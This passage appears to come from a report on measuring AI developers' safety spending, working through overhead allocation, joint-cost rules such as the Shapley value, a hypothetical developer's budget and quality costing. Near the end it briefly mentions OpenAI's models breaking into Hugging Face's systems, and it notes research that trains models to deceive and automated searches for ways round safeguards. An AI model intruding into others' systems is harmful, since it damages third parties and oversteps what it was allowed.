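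safety's charge = $600m × 10/80 + $400m × 10/70 = $75.0m + $57.1m = $132.1m

The step-down method takes the teams in order. If tools goes first, it charges $120 million to security, $60 million to safety and $420 million to others. Security's cost has now grown to $520 million, and the company divides that between safety and others, with nothing going back to tools:

safety's charge = $60.0m + $520m × 10/70 = $60.0m + $74.3m = $134.3m

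The order matters. If security went first, safety would bear $130.0 million.

The reciprocal method counts the services in both directions at once. Let *T* be the full cost of tools, including the protection it receives, and *S* the full cost of security, including the tools it uses. In millions of dollars:

*T* = 600 + 0.3 × *S*

*S* = 400 + 0.2 × *T*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *T* = 720 + 0.06 × *T*, so *T* is about 766.0 and *S* about 553.2. Safety bears a tenth of each:

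safety's charge = 0.1 × $766.0m + 0.1 × $553.2m = $131.9m

The two full costs add up to more than the $1,000 million the company spent, because each includes part of the other. The charges to safety and to others still total exactly $1,000 million. A company with 30 central teams would have 30 equations, which a spreadsheet can solve.

The reciprocal method is the best of the three in principle, since it uses all the information and does not depend on a chosen order of allocation. The choice of method hardly matters here, because the highest and lowest results differ by about 3%.

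### Changing the base

The 10% in the example came from headcount. The developer could just as well divide both teams' costs by chip-hours, of which safety uses 4%, or by jobs started, of which safety accounts for 15%. The next table changes safety's percentage for both teams and adjusts the percentage for others to match. The services that tools and security provide to each other stay the same.

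| Method | Chip-hours (4%) | Headcount (10%) | Jobs started (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $52.9m | $132.1m | $198.2m |
| Step-down, tools first | $53.7m | $134.3m | $201.4m |
| Step-down, security first | $52.0m | $130.0m | $195.0m |
| Reciprocal | $52.8m | $131.9m | $197.9m |

Changing the allocation method (down a column) changes the result by about 3%, while changing the base (across a row) almost quadruples it. The choice of base therefore deserves more of a developer's time than solving simultaneous equations.

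The method can matter more when safety relies heavily on one central team and very little on the other. If safety used 1% of the tools team's work and 30% of the security team's, with the services between the teams unchanged, it would be allocated $228.9 million under the step-down method with tools first, $129.0 million with security first, and $173.6 million under the reciprocal method. A company in that position should avoid the step-down method, or at least publish the order it used.

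Whether security counts as safety can matter more than both choices. A developer that counted the whole security team as safety would report $580 million, made up of its $400 million plus 30% of the tools team's cost, for the tools that safety and security use.

A good allocation base tracks whatever makes the central team's cost grow. Chip-hours are a poor base for the tools team, because launching a job on 10,000 chips takes about the same software as launching one on 10. The number of jobs started or the number of users would be better. For security, a company might reasonably split the cost into two pools, one divided by headcount and the other by chip-hours.

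Headcount is becoming a weaker measure of use as AI agents take over research tasks, because agents also use the internal tools and need security controls. If 300 safety staff run 600 agents while the other 2,700 employees run 17,400, safety makes up 10% of the staff but 4.3% of all users, human and AI. Using 4.3% instead of 10% for both teams would cut safety's charge under the reciprocal method from $131.9 million to $56.5 million.

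## Splitting the cost of work that serves both safety and capability

If the tools team logged every request, the developer could trace most of the team's cost and would not need to allocate it by a base such as headcount. But the developer cannot use logs to split a joint cost, such as the cost of a training run that makes a model both safer and more capable.

One way to tell shared use from a joint cost is to imagine that the developer gave up its safety aims. The safety team's jobs on a shared cluster would stop, freeing the chip-hours logged for them. A training run that serves both safety and capability would still go ahead, perhaps with as many chip-hours as before.

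### A training method with two results

OpenAI's older models learned from refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the user's request whether to answer in full or decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used instead for GPT-5. For each safety-related request, the model in training writes an answer, and OpenAI's software scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and from 0 to 1 for keeping to the company's content rules (*s*). The reward is the product of the two:

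*r* = *h* × *s*

Full instructions for making a weapon might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The training therefore pushes the model towards both helpfulness and safety, and every chip-hour spent on it serves both.

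The best evidence that the new reward improves both safety and helpfulness is a controlled comparison of two models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. The first was trained to refuse, and the second was trained with the new reward. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users, mostly about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, against 87% of the first's, and the second model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers also found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%.

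Helpfulness here means giving people more of what they asked for within the rules. A model can become more helpful without getting better at mathematics or hacking, so some definitions of capability work would exclude the gain. Customers would still notice it, so the run has a commercial result as well as a safety one.

Training an AI for both safety and helpfulness doesn't always achieve both. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents were trained on safety and helpfulness, in either order or together. The agents never learned strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained some. When safety training came first, its gains survived the later helpfulness training. A developer that trains in separate stages can log the hours of each stage and has much less joint cost to divide.

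A developer can also use its records to reduce the part of a mixed run that it counts as a joint cost. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run costs $10 million, and safety-related requests take 8% of its chip-hours. The developer can assign the other $9.2 million to capability. Of the remaining $800,000, it can trace $50,000 to scoring answers for safety and $50,000 to scoring them for helpfulness. That leaves a joint cost of $700,000, or 7% of the run. The division is imperfect because ordinary requests can affect safety too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* cites earlier studies which found that even training on harmless data could make a model less safe. But treating the whole $10 million as a joint cost would ignore most of the information in the developer's logs.

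### Factory methods for joint products

Sawmills have joint costs because one tree yields timber of several grades. In an example from the textbook chapter *Joint Costs and By Products*, a lumber company spends $250,000 in June to produce 600,000 board feet (a measure of volume) of Grade A timber and 200,000 of Grade B. The physical quantity method splits the cost in proportion to volume, so Grade A is assigned three-quarters of it.

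The sales value method divides the shared cost in proportion to what each product would sell for at the split, when the products separate. If Grade A sold for $0.60 a board foot and Grade B for $0.20, June's output would be worth $360,000 and $40,000, and the method would assign Grade A 90% of the cost.

Net realisable value suits products that need more work before sale. It is the final sales value minus the cost of that further work. If the company spent $40,000 drying and planing the Grade B timber and then sold it for $130,000, the timber's net realisable value would be $90,000. Grade B's share of the shared cost would be 90/450, or 20%.

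| Method | Grade A | Grade B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | $187,500 | $62,500 |
| Sales value at the split | $225,000 | $25,000 |
| Net realisable value | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Under the physical quantity method, unplaned Grade B timber seems to lose $22,500, although the company would save nothing by throwing it away. The sales value method avoids this by giving both grades the same profit margin. But ACCA, a professional body for accountants, says any method of splitting the joint cost is arbitrary. It says companies need the split to value their stock, but must look at the whole process to judge whether joint products are worth making.

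Like the other two methods, the physical quantity method needs something that safety lacks, in this case a unit that can measure both safety and capability. A developer might try test scores. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the safety rating rose by 3 percentage points and the new model led in helpfulness by 23 points, so dividing the cost in that ratio would assign 12% of it to safety. If the developer instead measured safety by the 33% fall in clearly unsafe answers, the same experiment would assign 59% to safety. Neither ratio is better, because points of safety and points of helpfulness don't measure the same thing.

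The sales value method needs separate prices for safety and capability, but customers buy a single model. A developer could estimate how much less customers would pay for a version without the safety training. But much of the benefit of safety goes to people who are not customers, such as those who would have been harmed by an attack that the training prevented. If customers would pay nothing extra to protect these people, the method would assign none of the shared cost to safety, however well the training worked.

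The net realisable value method also assumes that the products separate at some point. A refinery can pump petrol and diesel into different tanks, but the safety and capability gains from a training run stay in the same model weights. If a developer treated later safety tests as further work on a safety product with no price, that product's net realisable value would be negative.

### Stand-alone cost, incremental cost and the Shapley value

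Economists can divide a joint cost without units or prices if they know what each project would cost alone and what both cost together. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, a training run for capability alone would cost 80, one for safety alone would cost 50, and one for both costs 100. Write *C* for the cost of a project:

stand-alone cost of safety = *C*(safety) = 50

incremental cost of safety = *C*(both) − *C*(capability) = 100 − 80 = 20

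Combining the projects costs 100, compared with 130 for separate runs, which saves 30. If safety is charged its stand-alone cost of 50, capability is charged the other 50 and the whole saving goes to capability. If safety is charged only its incremental cost of 20, capability is charged 80 and the whole saving goes to safety.

Choosing between these two means deciding which project came first, and often there is no real order. Callen's *Financial Cost Allocations* (1977) gives the example of a company that makes two investments at the same time. The first-year depreciation of one investment (the part of its purchase price charged against that year's profit) is $178 if the accountant counts that investment first and $173 if second.

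The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way round this in 1953. The Shapley value considers every possible order, works out what each project adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. With two projects:

charge to safety = ½ × *C*(safety) + ½ × [*C*(both) − *C*(capability)] = ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35

With *n* projects, the charge to project *j* is a sum over every group *G* that includes *j*, where *g* is the number of projects in the group:

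charge to *j* = sum of [(*g* − 1)! × (*n* − *g*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*C*(*G*) − *C*(*G* without *j*)]

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which *j* arrives just after the other members of *G*, and the second is the cost *j* adds at that point.

A simpler rule divides the actual cost in proportion to the stand-alone costs, so safety bears 100 × 50 ÷ 130 = 38.5.

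| Rule | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost of safety | 20 | 80 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 65 |
| Proportional to stand-alone costs | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Stand-alone cost of safety | 50 | 50 |

Two common tests of fairness limit how the cost can be split. A project should be charged no more than its stand-alone cost, since otherwise it would be cheaper to do alone, and no less than its incremental cost, since otherwise the other project subsidises it. Any charge to safety between 20 and 50 passes both tests. All-or-nothing rules fall outside that range. Dean and Larsen's definition would charge safety 0 for this run, and a definition that counts any work with a safety benefit would charge it 100.

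The Shapley value depends on how the developer lists its projects, which is a weakness when the figures are published. Suppose the costs above consist of 30 for set-up, which any run needs, plus 50 for capability and 20 for safety. With two projects, each is charged half of the set-up, so safety's charge is 35. If the developer listed coding and science as separate capability projects, each of the three projects would be charged a third of the set-up, and safety's charge would fall to 30. If it instead kept capability whole and listed refusals and honesty as separate safety projects, safety's total charge would rise to 40. The incremental cost of safety would be 20 in every case.

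The calculation also changes if the two aims conflict. Suppose helpfulness training undid some of the safety training, so that a run achieving both cost 140. The incremental cost of safety would then be 60, more than its stand-alone cost, and no charge could pass both fairness tests. The Shapley value could still be calculated, and would be 55. Callen assumes that combining projects never makes them worse, but cites a version of the theory by Loehman and Whinston that does not need this assumption. AI developers may well need that version, since the agents in the 2026 experiments struggled to be both safe and helpful.

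### Estimating the cost of projects that nobody runs

Of the three costs in the example, only the 100 would appear in a developer's records, because the other two are for projects that never took place.

Other industries have better ways to estimate what it would cost to serve one user or purpose alone. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared proportional rules, the Shapley value and several other methods on a Swedish water supply system. Engineers can estimate what a town would pay for its own waterworks from the price of pipes and pumps and from similar waterworks elsewhere. AI developers have no comparable examples, because nobody trains a leading model for safety alone.

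A safety-only project is hard even to define. A model that refused every request would do almost no harm and cost very little to make. OpenAI's reward formula guards against this, since a reward based on *s* alone would give such a model the maximum score. If the stand-alone cost of safety were close to 0, its Shapley charge would be 10. If the safety-only project had to produce a usable model, it would also need most of the capability training. Its cost might then approach 100, which would make the Shapley charge 60.

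A developer could get better estimates by experiment. OpenAI's comparison is the closest published example, because the refusal-trained model is roughly what the company would have made without the new reward for helpfulness. The two models had the same amount of safety training, so they presumably cost about the same. If training on the same requests for helpfulness alone also cost the same, then training for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, and for both would each cost 100. Safety's charge would be 0 by incremental cost, 50 by the Shapley value or the proportional rule, and 100 by stand-alone cost, so even this comparison would leave the widest possible range.

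The experiment also shows how hard it is to hold results constant. A stand-alone cost should be the cost of reaching the same level of safety by itself, but the refusal-trained model did slightly worse. More training might or might not have closed the gap.

Incremental cost needs only one hypothetical figure, but it is very sensitive to errors in that figure. In the invented case, if the estimate of 80 could be off by 10%, the incremental cost of safety could be anything from 12 to 28. The problem gets worse as safety becomes a smaller part of a run. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the developer thinks it would have cost $97 million without any safety training, give or take 5%. The incremental cost of safety is then between about −$2 million and $8 million.

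Small test runs would be cheaper than full ones, but the developer would have to assume that the proportions held at full scale. An auditor could check the arithmetic but would have little basis for checking that assumption. The developer would also have a stake in the result, because each dollar it added to its estimate of the stand-alone cost of safety would raise safety's Shapley charge by 50 cents.

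### Whether evidence can settle an allocation

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas raised an objection that better estimates would not remove. In two studies for the American Accounting Association, in 1969 and 1974, he argued that most allocations in financial accounts are "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could show them to be right or wrong.

As Callen explains, Thomas worked mainly with depreciation. An accountant spreading a machine's cost over several years might charge each year in proportion to the revenue the machine earns that year. But a machine earns revenue only together with other machines, workers and buildings. Because these interact, no observation can isolate the machine's share of the revenue, and any division of it is as easy to justify as any other.

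The same argument applies to the invented training run. If one accountant charges safety 20 and another charges it 50, they still agree about the invoice, the chip-hours and the behaviour of the finished model, and they could also agree about what separate runs would have cost. No test of the model would show that either of them had made a mistake. A traced cost is different, because a developer that reports 5,000 chip-hours for a job is wrong if the job used 500.

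Thomas also proposed a measure of how much this matters in a given case, the "range of ambiguity", which is the amount by which a charge can vary with the choice of method. In the invented case, the charge can vary from 20 to 50, a difference of nearly a third of the cost of the run. For the investment in Callen's example, it varies only from $173 to $178. Thomas's logic applies equally to both, but few readers of accounts would care about a $5 difference.

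Callen's reply is that an allocation is not arbitrary if it is the only one that meets reasonable conditions. He takes three from the economist Jan Mossin, here in slightly simpler words:

- A project that does not interact with the rest of the firm bears a charge based only on its own costs and revenues.
- If two projects do not interact with each other, the charge for both together is the sum of their separate charges.
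- Projects with the same costs and revenues bear the same charge.

Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, so anyone who accepts them and the cost estimates must charge 35 to safety. This is better than picking a number, because people can often agree on general conditions before they know whom the result will favour. But it does not refute Thomas, because evidence cannot show that the three conditions are true either. Callen relies on agreement among accountants instead of a test against the facts, and he concedes that without a uniquely justifiable scheme, Thomas is "probably correct".

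Other reasonable conditions lead to other rules. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, starts from the worry that managers will change how they produce things in order to lower their own charges. He wants a method to reward efficiency, so that a product bears a lower unit cost if its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) falls across the board. The only symmetric method that does this is the Aumann-Shapley price:

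unit charge to a product = its average marginal cost as the output of every product grows in proportion from zero to its actual level

This method needs the quantity of each product, so it fails for safety just as the physical quantity method does.

An allocation can also be useful without being true. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could treat Shapley's conditions as accounting conventions and use them to set internal charges that give managers good incentives. A firm that did so could at least check whether its managers made better decisions.

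The right figure for a training run depends on the decision. A developer that wants to know how much it would save by dropping its safety aims needs the incremental cost, 20. A charity that might fund the safety project separately needs the stand-alone cost, 50. Two funders who have agreed to split the saving from sharing the run equally need the Shapley value, 35.

Someone comparing developers could measure how much each devotes to safety in more than one way. Incremental cost comes closest to measuring what a developer gave up. But as OpenAI's example suggests, it could be zero for a run that did a great deal for safety, and a reader might take the zero to mean that the developer made no effort.

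If every developer used the Shapley value with the same two projects, differences between their figures could not come from the choice of rule. They could still come from the estimated stand-alone costs, which outsiders cannot check. For public figures, this is a bigger obstacle than Thomas's argument, because people can agree on a rule but would still have no way to verify the cost of a run that never happened.

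*Allocations of joint and common costs*, a review of the research, found that a large literature had only a limited effect on how firms allocate costs, perhaps partly because researchers worked from conflicting assumptions. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy call cost allocation a long-standing, unresolved problem and propose gradual changes to existing practice instead of a radical solution.

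None of these objections applies to the total of 100, which is the same under every rule and which an auditor can check against the logs. A developer can therefore report the undivided cost of mixed work on a separate line and describe what the work was for. If it has run the necessary experiments, it could also give the incremental and stand-alone costs as a range, labelled as estimates.

### The cost of the base model

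Safety researchers mostly experiment on models that their company trained to sell. Suppose a base model (the product of the main training run, before post-training) cost $1 billion, and safety experiments account for 2% of the text the company has since processed with it. Splitting the cost in proportion to use would count $20 million as safety spending.

The trouble with this calculation is that using a model does not use it up. When a safety team uses a chip-hour, other teams lose it, but any number of researchers can run copies of the same weights without adding to the original training cost. Running the copies does cost money, but the developer can trace those chip-hours and should charge them to safety.

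Under the incremental cost method, none of the $1 billion training cost counts as safety spending if the company would have trained the model anyway. Under the Shapley value, safety's share depends on what the safety researchers would have done without the model. If they could have used a model that anyone can download free, their stand-alone cost would be close to zero, and so would safety's share. If they needed an equally advanced model and had to train it themselves, their stand-alone cost would be $1 billion and safety's share would be $500 million. A developer with $200 million of traced safety costs could therefore report $700 million by assuming the second case.

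Dean and Larsen count the training of more capable models as capability computing, which agrees with the incremental result. This is right for any model that a company trains to sell. If a developer could charge training to safety because it sincerely believed it built advanced models partly for its safety researchers to study, its reported safety spending would rise every time it trained a larger model, even if the safety teams did nothing new.

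Some training is a safety cost because it would not happen without safety research. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people so that they can practise detecting deception, and that extra training is a direct cost of their work. Filtering instructions for making pathogens out of the training data is also a safety cost. Dean and Larsen list data filtering under capability, but that is hard to justify when the filter has no other purpose. If a safety team keeps an old model running after the last customer has moved to a newer one, the chips it uses from then on are a safety cost, while the money spent training it remains a capability cost.

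## One set of accounts under seven rules, and where the factory comparison fails

After deciding how to treat idle chips, mixed duties and joint costs, a developer still has to combine those decisions into one figure. The hypothetical developer below spends $10,000 million a year.

| Cost | $m | How it relates to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for customers | 2,000 | Not safety |
| Computing for capability research | 3,400 | Not safety |
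| Computing for safety research | 200 | Safety |
| Misuse classifiers | 200 | Safety under a broad definition |
| Post-training for both safety and capability | 500 | Mixed |
| Idle computing | 700 | Overhead |
| Safety staff | 150 | Safety |
| Capability staff | 700 | Not safety |
| Staff with mixed duties | 250 | Mixed |
| Product and sales staff | 500 | Not safety |
| Administrative staff | 400 | Overhead |
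| Shared tools | 600 | Overhead |
| Security | 400 | Overhead |
| Total | 10,000 | |

These proportions are realistic where outsiders can check them. The invented company is about the size of Anthropic in 2025 and spends 70% of its budget on computing, the share Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic that year. It spends 20% on staff, compared with 15% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% at Z.ai in the first half of that year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Customers use 29% of the invented company's computing. Gan calculates from one leading developer's 2026 accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that developer's computing spending.

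Safety research takes 4.9% of the company's research computing, a little less than Anthropic's 6%. The company's safety share depends heavily on the $750 million figure for mixed work, which is a guess because no developer has published the amount.

### Seven safety shares

The company has $2,100 million of overheads. The other $7,900 million is the direct cost of serving customers, developing and selling products, and doing research, with mixed work counted as research.

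| Rule | Working ($m) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced safety only | 350 ÷ 10,000 | 3.5% |
| Traced safety, single overhead rate | 350 ÷ 7,900 | 4.4% |
| Traced safety, overheads by use | (350 + 22.2 + 131.9 + 37.5) ÷ 10,000 | 5.4% |
| Single rate, adding classifiers | (350 + 200) ÷ 7,900 | 7.0% |
| Single rate, adding classifiers and half the mixed work | (350 + 200 + 375) ÷ 7,900 | 11.7% |
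| Single rate, adding classifiers and all the mixed work | (350 + 200 + 750) ÷ 7,900 | 16.5% |
| Traced safety and all the mixed work, as a share of direct research spending | (350 + 750) ÷ 5,200 | 21.2% |

The traced $350 million is $200 million of computing and $150 million of staff. The 3.5% share is low partly because the company includes its overheads in the total but charges none of them to safety. With a single overhead rate, the overheads cancel out, so the calculation shows only direct costs.

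When overheads are charged by use, safety research bears $22.2 million of the cost of idle computing, because it uses 200 of the 6,300 units that are not idle. Safety also uses a tenth of the work of the tools and security teams, which comes to $131.9 million under the reciprocal method. Safety staff account for $150 million of the $1,600 million spent on staff outside administration, so safety bears $37.5 million of the administrative cost.

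The $5,200 million of direct research spending in the last row covers computing and staff for capability, safety and mixed work. It excludes spending on customers, classifiers, product and sales staff, and all overhead.

### Which choices matter most

The highest of the seven shares is six times the lowest, even though the company's spending is the same in every row. The next table changes one choice at a time.

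| Choice | Lower share | Higher share | Difference in points | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count none or all of the mixed work | 7.0% | 16.5% | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Divide by all spending or by direct research spending | 11.0% | 21.2% | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Leave out or count classifiers | 4.4% | 7.0% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Charge no overheads or charge them by use | 3.5% | 5.4% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The choice of overhead rule changes safety's share by about two percentage points. The definition of safety and the treatment of mixed work together change it by twelve, from 4.4% to 16.5%. The choice of overhead method within the by-use calculation matters even less than the choice of rule. Safety's share would be 4.6% if the company divided the tools and security costs by chip-hours instead of headcount, and 6.1% if it divided them by jobs started.

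Dividing by direct research spending instead of all spending almost doubles any safety share, so the increase in percentage points is larger when the company counts more work as safety. The share rises by ten points when mixed work is included, but only by about three, from 3.5% to 6.7%, when the company counts traced safety alone.

When safety work is measured as a share of research spending, the share can also rise without any change in safety work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that has slowed its development, capability research takes only 20% of computing. If the invented company cut its capability computing to that level, from $3,400 million to $1,400 million, and used the freed chips to serve customers, its traced safety work would go from 6.7% to 10.9% of direct research spending but stay at 3.5% of all spending.

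The ranking would be different for a laboratory with no customers and little mixed work, where the overhead rule would matter most. Suppose the company had no computing for customers, no classifiers and no product or sales staff, and nine-tenths of its mixed work became capability work. Its total spending would be $7,300 million, and traced safety would be 4.8% of that. Charging overheads by use would raise the share to 7.8%, if safety still used a tenth of the tools and security teams' work. Dividing traced safety by direct research spending would give 6.7%, and counting the remaining mixed work as safety would raise the 4.8% to 5.8%.

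Overheads would also matter more if the central teams were much larger and safety researchers used them heavily. If tools and security cost three times as much in the original company, the gap between charging no overheads and charging them by use would grow from 1.9 points to 3.8, which is still less than the effect of the mixed work.

### Where the factory comparison fails

Methods for dividing factory overheads therefore deal with one of the smaller sources of disagreement. They were designed for factories, which differ from AI developers in several ways.

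A furniture factory spreads its overheads over tables and chairs, which are separate objects, but safety is often a property of the product, like the strength of a table. That strength comes from the timber, the joints and the design, so an accountant would struggle to say how much the factory spent on it. The safety that a model gains in post-training is just as hard to cost.

Safety also has no countable output. If one factory makes a table for $80 and another makes the same table for $100, the first is more efficient. But spending figures can't show whether a developer that spends $350 million on safety is doing twice as much as one that spends $175 million, or the same amount half as efficiently.

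Safety also has no price of its own, so a developer that miscalculates its safety share loses no orders as a result and lacks a check on mistakes that a factory has. A factory that charges too much overhead to its chairs, and sets its prices accordingly, will lose orders to competitors and have a reason to look for the error.

Economists who model safety spending have to fill this gap with an assumption. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of computing that goes to safety, not on the amount. A developer that doubled its computing and kept a 5% safety share would learn no faster. If learning depends on the amount instead, the safety share is a poor guide to progress, and the number of chip-hours would be more useful to readers.

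Incentives also differ, because a manufacturer normally gains from keeping its costs down, except in cases such as cost-plus contracts, while an AI developer can gain from reporting a high safety cost, especially if it has a target to meet. Gan mentions OpenAI's 20% pledge and a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The invented company exceeds 20% under only one of the seven rules and reaches a third under none.

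The company can raise its reported safety share from 3.5% to 16.5% at almost no cost by changing the rule to count classifiers and mixed work and apply a single overhead rate. To reach 16.5% with traced safety spending alone, it would have to move about $1.3 billion a year out of other work.

Sometimes a developer gains from reporting a low cost instead. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses laws that apply only to models whose development exceeds a cost or computing threshold. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to teach V3.

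Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society when measuring a model against a legal threshold, so that the threshold doesn't discourage such work. This gives a developer a second reason to describe its work as safety, because the label could keep a model below the threshold as well as raise the developer's safety share. Casper and colleagues recognise this danger and would require a detailed justification that auditors could check.

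AI development also changes faster than most cost systems do. A factory may make the same table for years, so a standard time set in January is usually still right in December. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. If spending grew steadily at that rate, the first quarter would account for 14% of the year's total and the last quarter for 39%. A developer that measured each team's use of shared services in January and applied those percentages all year would be basing its allocation on the quarter with the least spending.

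Plans for safety projects can change within months as well. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September so it could use the resources for another goal that it expected to benefit safety more. If the company had charged costs according to its original plan, the total for safety might still have been right, but the amounts for the Moonshot projects and the other goal would have been wrong.

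Computing can also move quickly between safety and capability work, whereas a furniture factory can't turn its varnishing room into a sawmill as fast. Anthropic's share-sale filing, in a passage that Gan quotes, describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revise accounting standards often, for example every quarter or six months. Frequent revisions would keep the definitions current but make trends harder to read. If the invented company reported 7.0% in one half-year and 11.7% in the next, the whole increase could come from a new rule on mixed work. The company would need to recalculate the earlier figure under the new rule to make the two comparable.

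### What still carries over

Factory methods still suit the parts of a developer that resemble a factory, such as a cluster that produces chip-hours or a tools team that handles requests. They work less well for a research team and worst for a training run with two results.

The most useful factory habit may be making the costs of all activities add up to the company's total. A developer that publishes only a safety share can increase it without saying which other share has fallen. Full accounts would show this. With a single overhead rate and classifiers counted as safety, the invented company's spending divides in one of two ways:

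| Use | Mixed work counted as capability | Mixed work counted as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| Capability research | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Customers, product and sales | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Total | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A company might want to tell regulators that its post-training is safety work and tell investors that the same training makes its models more capable. Both statements can be true, but the company can count the $500 million only once if its accounts are to add up.

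### Quality costing

Manufacturers have a closer parallel to safety spending in quality costing, which the American quality expert Armand Feigenbaum described in 1956. Quality is also a property of the product, has no separate price and depends on people in many departments. Feigenbaum did not try to find a single cost of making a good product. He grouped costs by what they do about defects:

- Prevention costs pay for stopping defects from occurring, for example by training workers.
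- Appraisal costs pay for looking for defects, for example by inspecting finished tables.
- Internal failure costs come from defects that the factory finds before sale, such as the cost of repairing a cracked table.
- External failure costs come from defects that reach customers, such as refunds.

The same categories fit much of an AI developer's safety work. In the invented company, safety research, safety staff and classifiers cost $550 million before overheads, which might divide as follows:

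| Category | Safety work | Cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Research on making models safer | 210 |
| Appraisal | Tests for dangerous abilities; misuse classifiers | 300 |
| Internal failure | Retraining a model that failed a safety test | 25 |
| External failure | Investigating misuse or accidents after release | 15 |

The main advantage of quality accounts is that readers can tell a safety effort from the cost of a mistake. Suppose a released model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, and the company spends another $100 million investigating the attack and retraining the model. A single safety figure would rise from $550 million to $650 million, so the company might appear more committed to safety because of the attack. Quality accounts would show failure costs rising from $40 million to $140 million, with no change in prevention or appraisal costs.

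Appraisal also has outputs that a company can count. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

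A developer in that position with cost figures for both the automated system and the bounty could compare their costs per weakness found. This measure is close to a factory's unit cost, but it needs careful interpretation. If the automated system found fewer weaknesses the following year, its cost per weakness would rise, either because the system had got worse or because the safeguards had improved. Weaknesses also differ in importance, so the company would need to weight them.

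Quality costing doesn't solve the problem of mixed work. If a new saw cuts timber faster and also leaves fewer cracks, part of its price is a prevention cost, but the factory has no record of how large that part is. Likewise, part of the invented company's $500 million of post-training is safety spending, but the company has no record of how much.

Failure costs are an even bigger difficulty. Quality costing can persuade a manufacturer to spend more on prevention because the manufacturer bears much of the cost of its defects. If $1 million spent on better machines saves $3 million in repairs and refunds, the factory gains $2 million. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model falls on people outside the company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, OpenAI's accounts would have included the cost of its own investigation but not the time Hugging Face's staff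 spent responding to the attack.

The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in any year's accounts. Suppose an accident would cost the public $1 trillion. If the chance of it happening in a year is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is $1 billion a year, almost twice what the invented company spends on safety before overheads. The company's records would look the same in both cases until the accident happened.

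Low failure costs can also mean that a developer does little monitoring, and so discovers few incidents and spends little on investigating them. Prevention and appraisal costs are therefore more useful than failure costs for comparing developers, though a developer could still inflate them by relabelling other work.

Even manufacturers use quality costing less than its advantages might suggest. *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that most quality management programmes did not use it, but that companies which adopted it reduced their quality costs and improved quality for customers. Companies whose programmes failed may have been less likely to publish their results.

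Schiffauerova and Thomson concluded that a company has to choose a version that suits its situation and needs. That is good advice for managers who want to reduce defects, but two AI developers that followed it might classify the same classifier differently, one as appraisal because it inspects requests and the other as prevention because it blocks the dangerous ones.

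## How common allocation rules have worked in other fields

A single mandatory rule would stop developers from choosing whichever costing method suits them. Charities, universities, manufacturers and research departments have worked under such rules, and researchers or auditors have checked whether the resulting figures are comparable.

### Charities

US accounting rules require charities to divide their spending among programmes (the work a charity exists to do), administration and fundraising. Larger charities also publish the split each year on a tax form, the Form 990. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes two ratios that donors often use:

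programme-spending ratio = programme spending ÷ total spending

fundraising-efficiency ratio = fundraising costs ÷ contributions

The programme-spending ratio has the same form as safety's share of all spending. According to the article, donors and charity watchdogs rely too heavily on these ratios because many charities can't provide good information about their own effectiveness.

Some of a charity's spending serves two purposes. A health charity may post a letter that describes the signs of a stroke and also asks for money. Under a rule that American accountants adopted in 1998, the charity can count part of the letter's cost as programme spending only if the letter passes three tests:

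- Purpose: the letter must help to carry out the charity's mission. It fails if most of the pay of the people running the campaign depends on how much they raise.
- Audience: the charity must send it to people who need the information or can act on it. It normally fails if the charity chose them because they had given before.
- Content: the letter must ask readers to do something specific that advances the mission, such as calling an ambulance at the first signs of a stroke.

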